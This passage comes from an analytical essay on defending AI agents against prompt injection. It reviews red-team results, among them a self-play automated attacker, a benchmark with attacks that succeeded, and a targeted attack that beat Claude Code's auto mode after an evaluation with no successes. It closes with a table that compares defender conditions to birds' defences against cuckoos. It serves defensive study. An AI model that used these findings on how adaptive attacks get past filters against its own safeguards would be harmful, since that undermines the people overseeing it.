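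A score near zero may also mean a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker through self-play to find new weaknesses. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It describes itself as the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

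Claude Code's auto mode shows the largest gap between two tests. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of an outside evaluation in July 2026, in which the firm Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

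Both results can be correct. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.4%. But the attempts came from 72 scenarios run ten times each, and if repeats within a scenario always end the same way, the rate could be as high as about 4%. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the 72 scenarios, which a real attacker can choose.

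On matched tests, Anthropic's newer models are mostly harder to hijack than their predecessors. Few of these figures isolate what a filter contributes. The February result for Opus 4.6 comes closest, with safeguards lowering the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. None of the figures shows whether an owner is winning, because that also depends on false rejections, the harm from each successful attack and what attackers had to spend.

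### Conditions that favour the defender

The table lists conditions under which a defender is likely to stay ahead, and a sign that each condition is failing. "Inferred" means that evidence from animals or models of them supports the condition, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI agents.

| Condition | Biological evidence | AI evidence | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender updates as fast as attackers adapt | Prinias' eggs evolved away from cuckoo finches' eggs, and the match did not detectably improve in 50 years | Yang and colleagues cut attack success from 36.4% to 4.2% by training against new attacks, but they also built the attacker | Attackers beat each update sooner than the last |
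| Trusted text stays distinctive | Lahti found that weavers without cuckoos lost distinctive eggs and rejected fewer foreign ones | With correct source labels, Sheltron's false rejections on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4% in Liu's test | False rejections rise although the filter has not changed |
| Attackers cannot copy the feature that the defender checks | Yellow-browed leaf warblers reject eggs that are too large, and cuckoos no longer seem to use them | Adaptive attacks did no better than static ones against CaMeL and ROPE in tests by Ma and colleagues | Each success takes fewer attempts |
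| False rejections do little harm | Reed warblers gain from rejecting close copies only above 19% parasitism, according to Davies | At default thresholds, PIGuard stopped 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks and Horizon-Labs stopped none | Users work around the filter |
| The defender meets enough attacks to keep learning | Long-standing cowbird hosts reject more than new ones | Inferred | Months pass without a confirmed injection or an adaptive test |
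| Updates suit the agents under attack | Chaffinch eggs changed more than those of wandering bramblings, as Vikan and colleagues predicted | Inferred | One agent's catch rate falls while the average holds steady |
| A later defence uses different evidence | Superb fairy-wrens accept cuckoo eggs but abandon about 40% of cuckoo chicks | On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 28.0% against PIGuard | The same injections get past both defences |
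| A successful attack can do only limited harm | Splendid fairy-wrens can breed again after raising a cuckoo | Combined defences kept the worst leak in 5,000 attacks to a severity of 0.10 | The agent gains new powers and nobody recalculates *E* |
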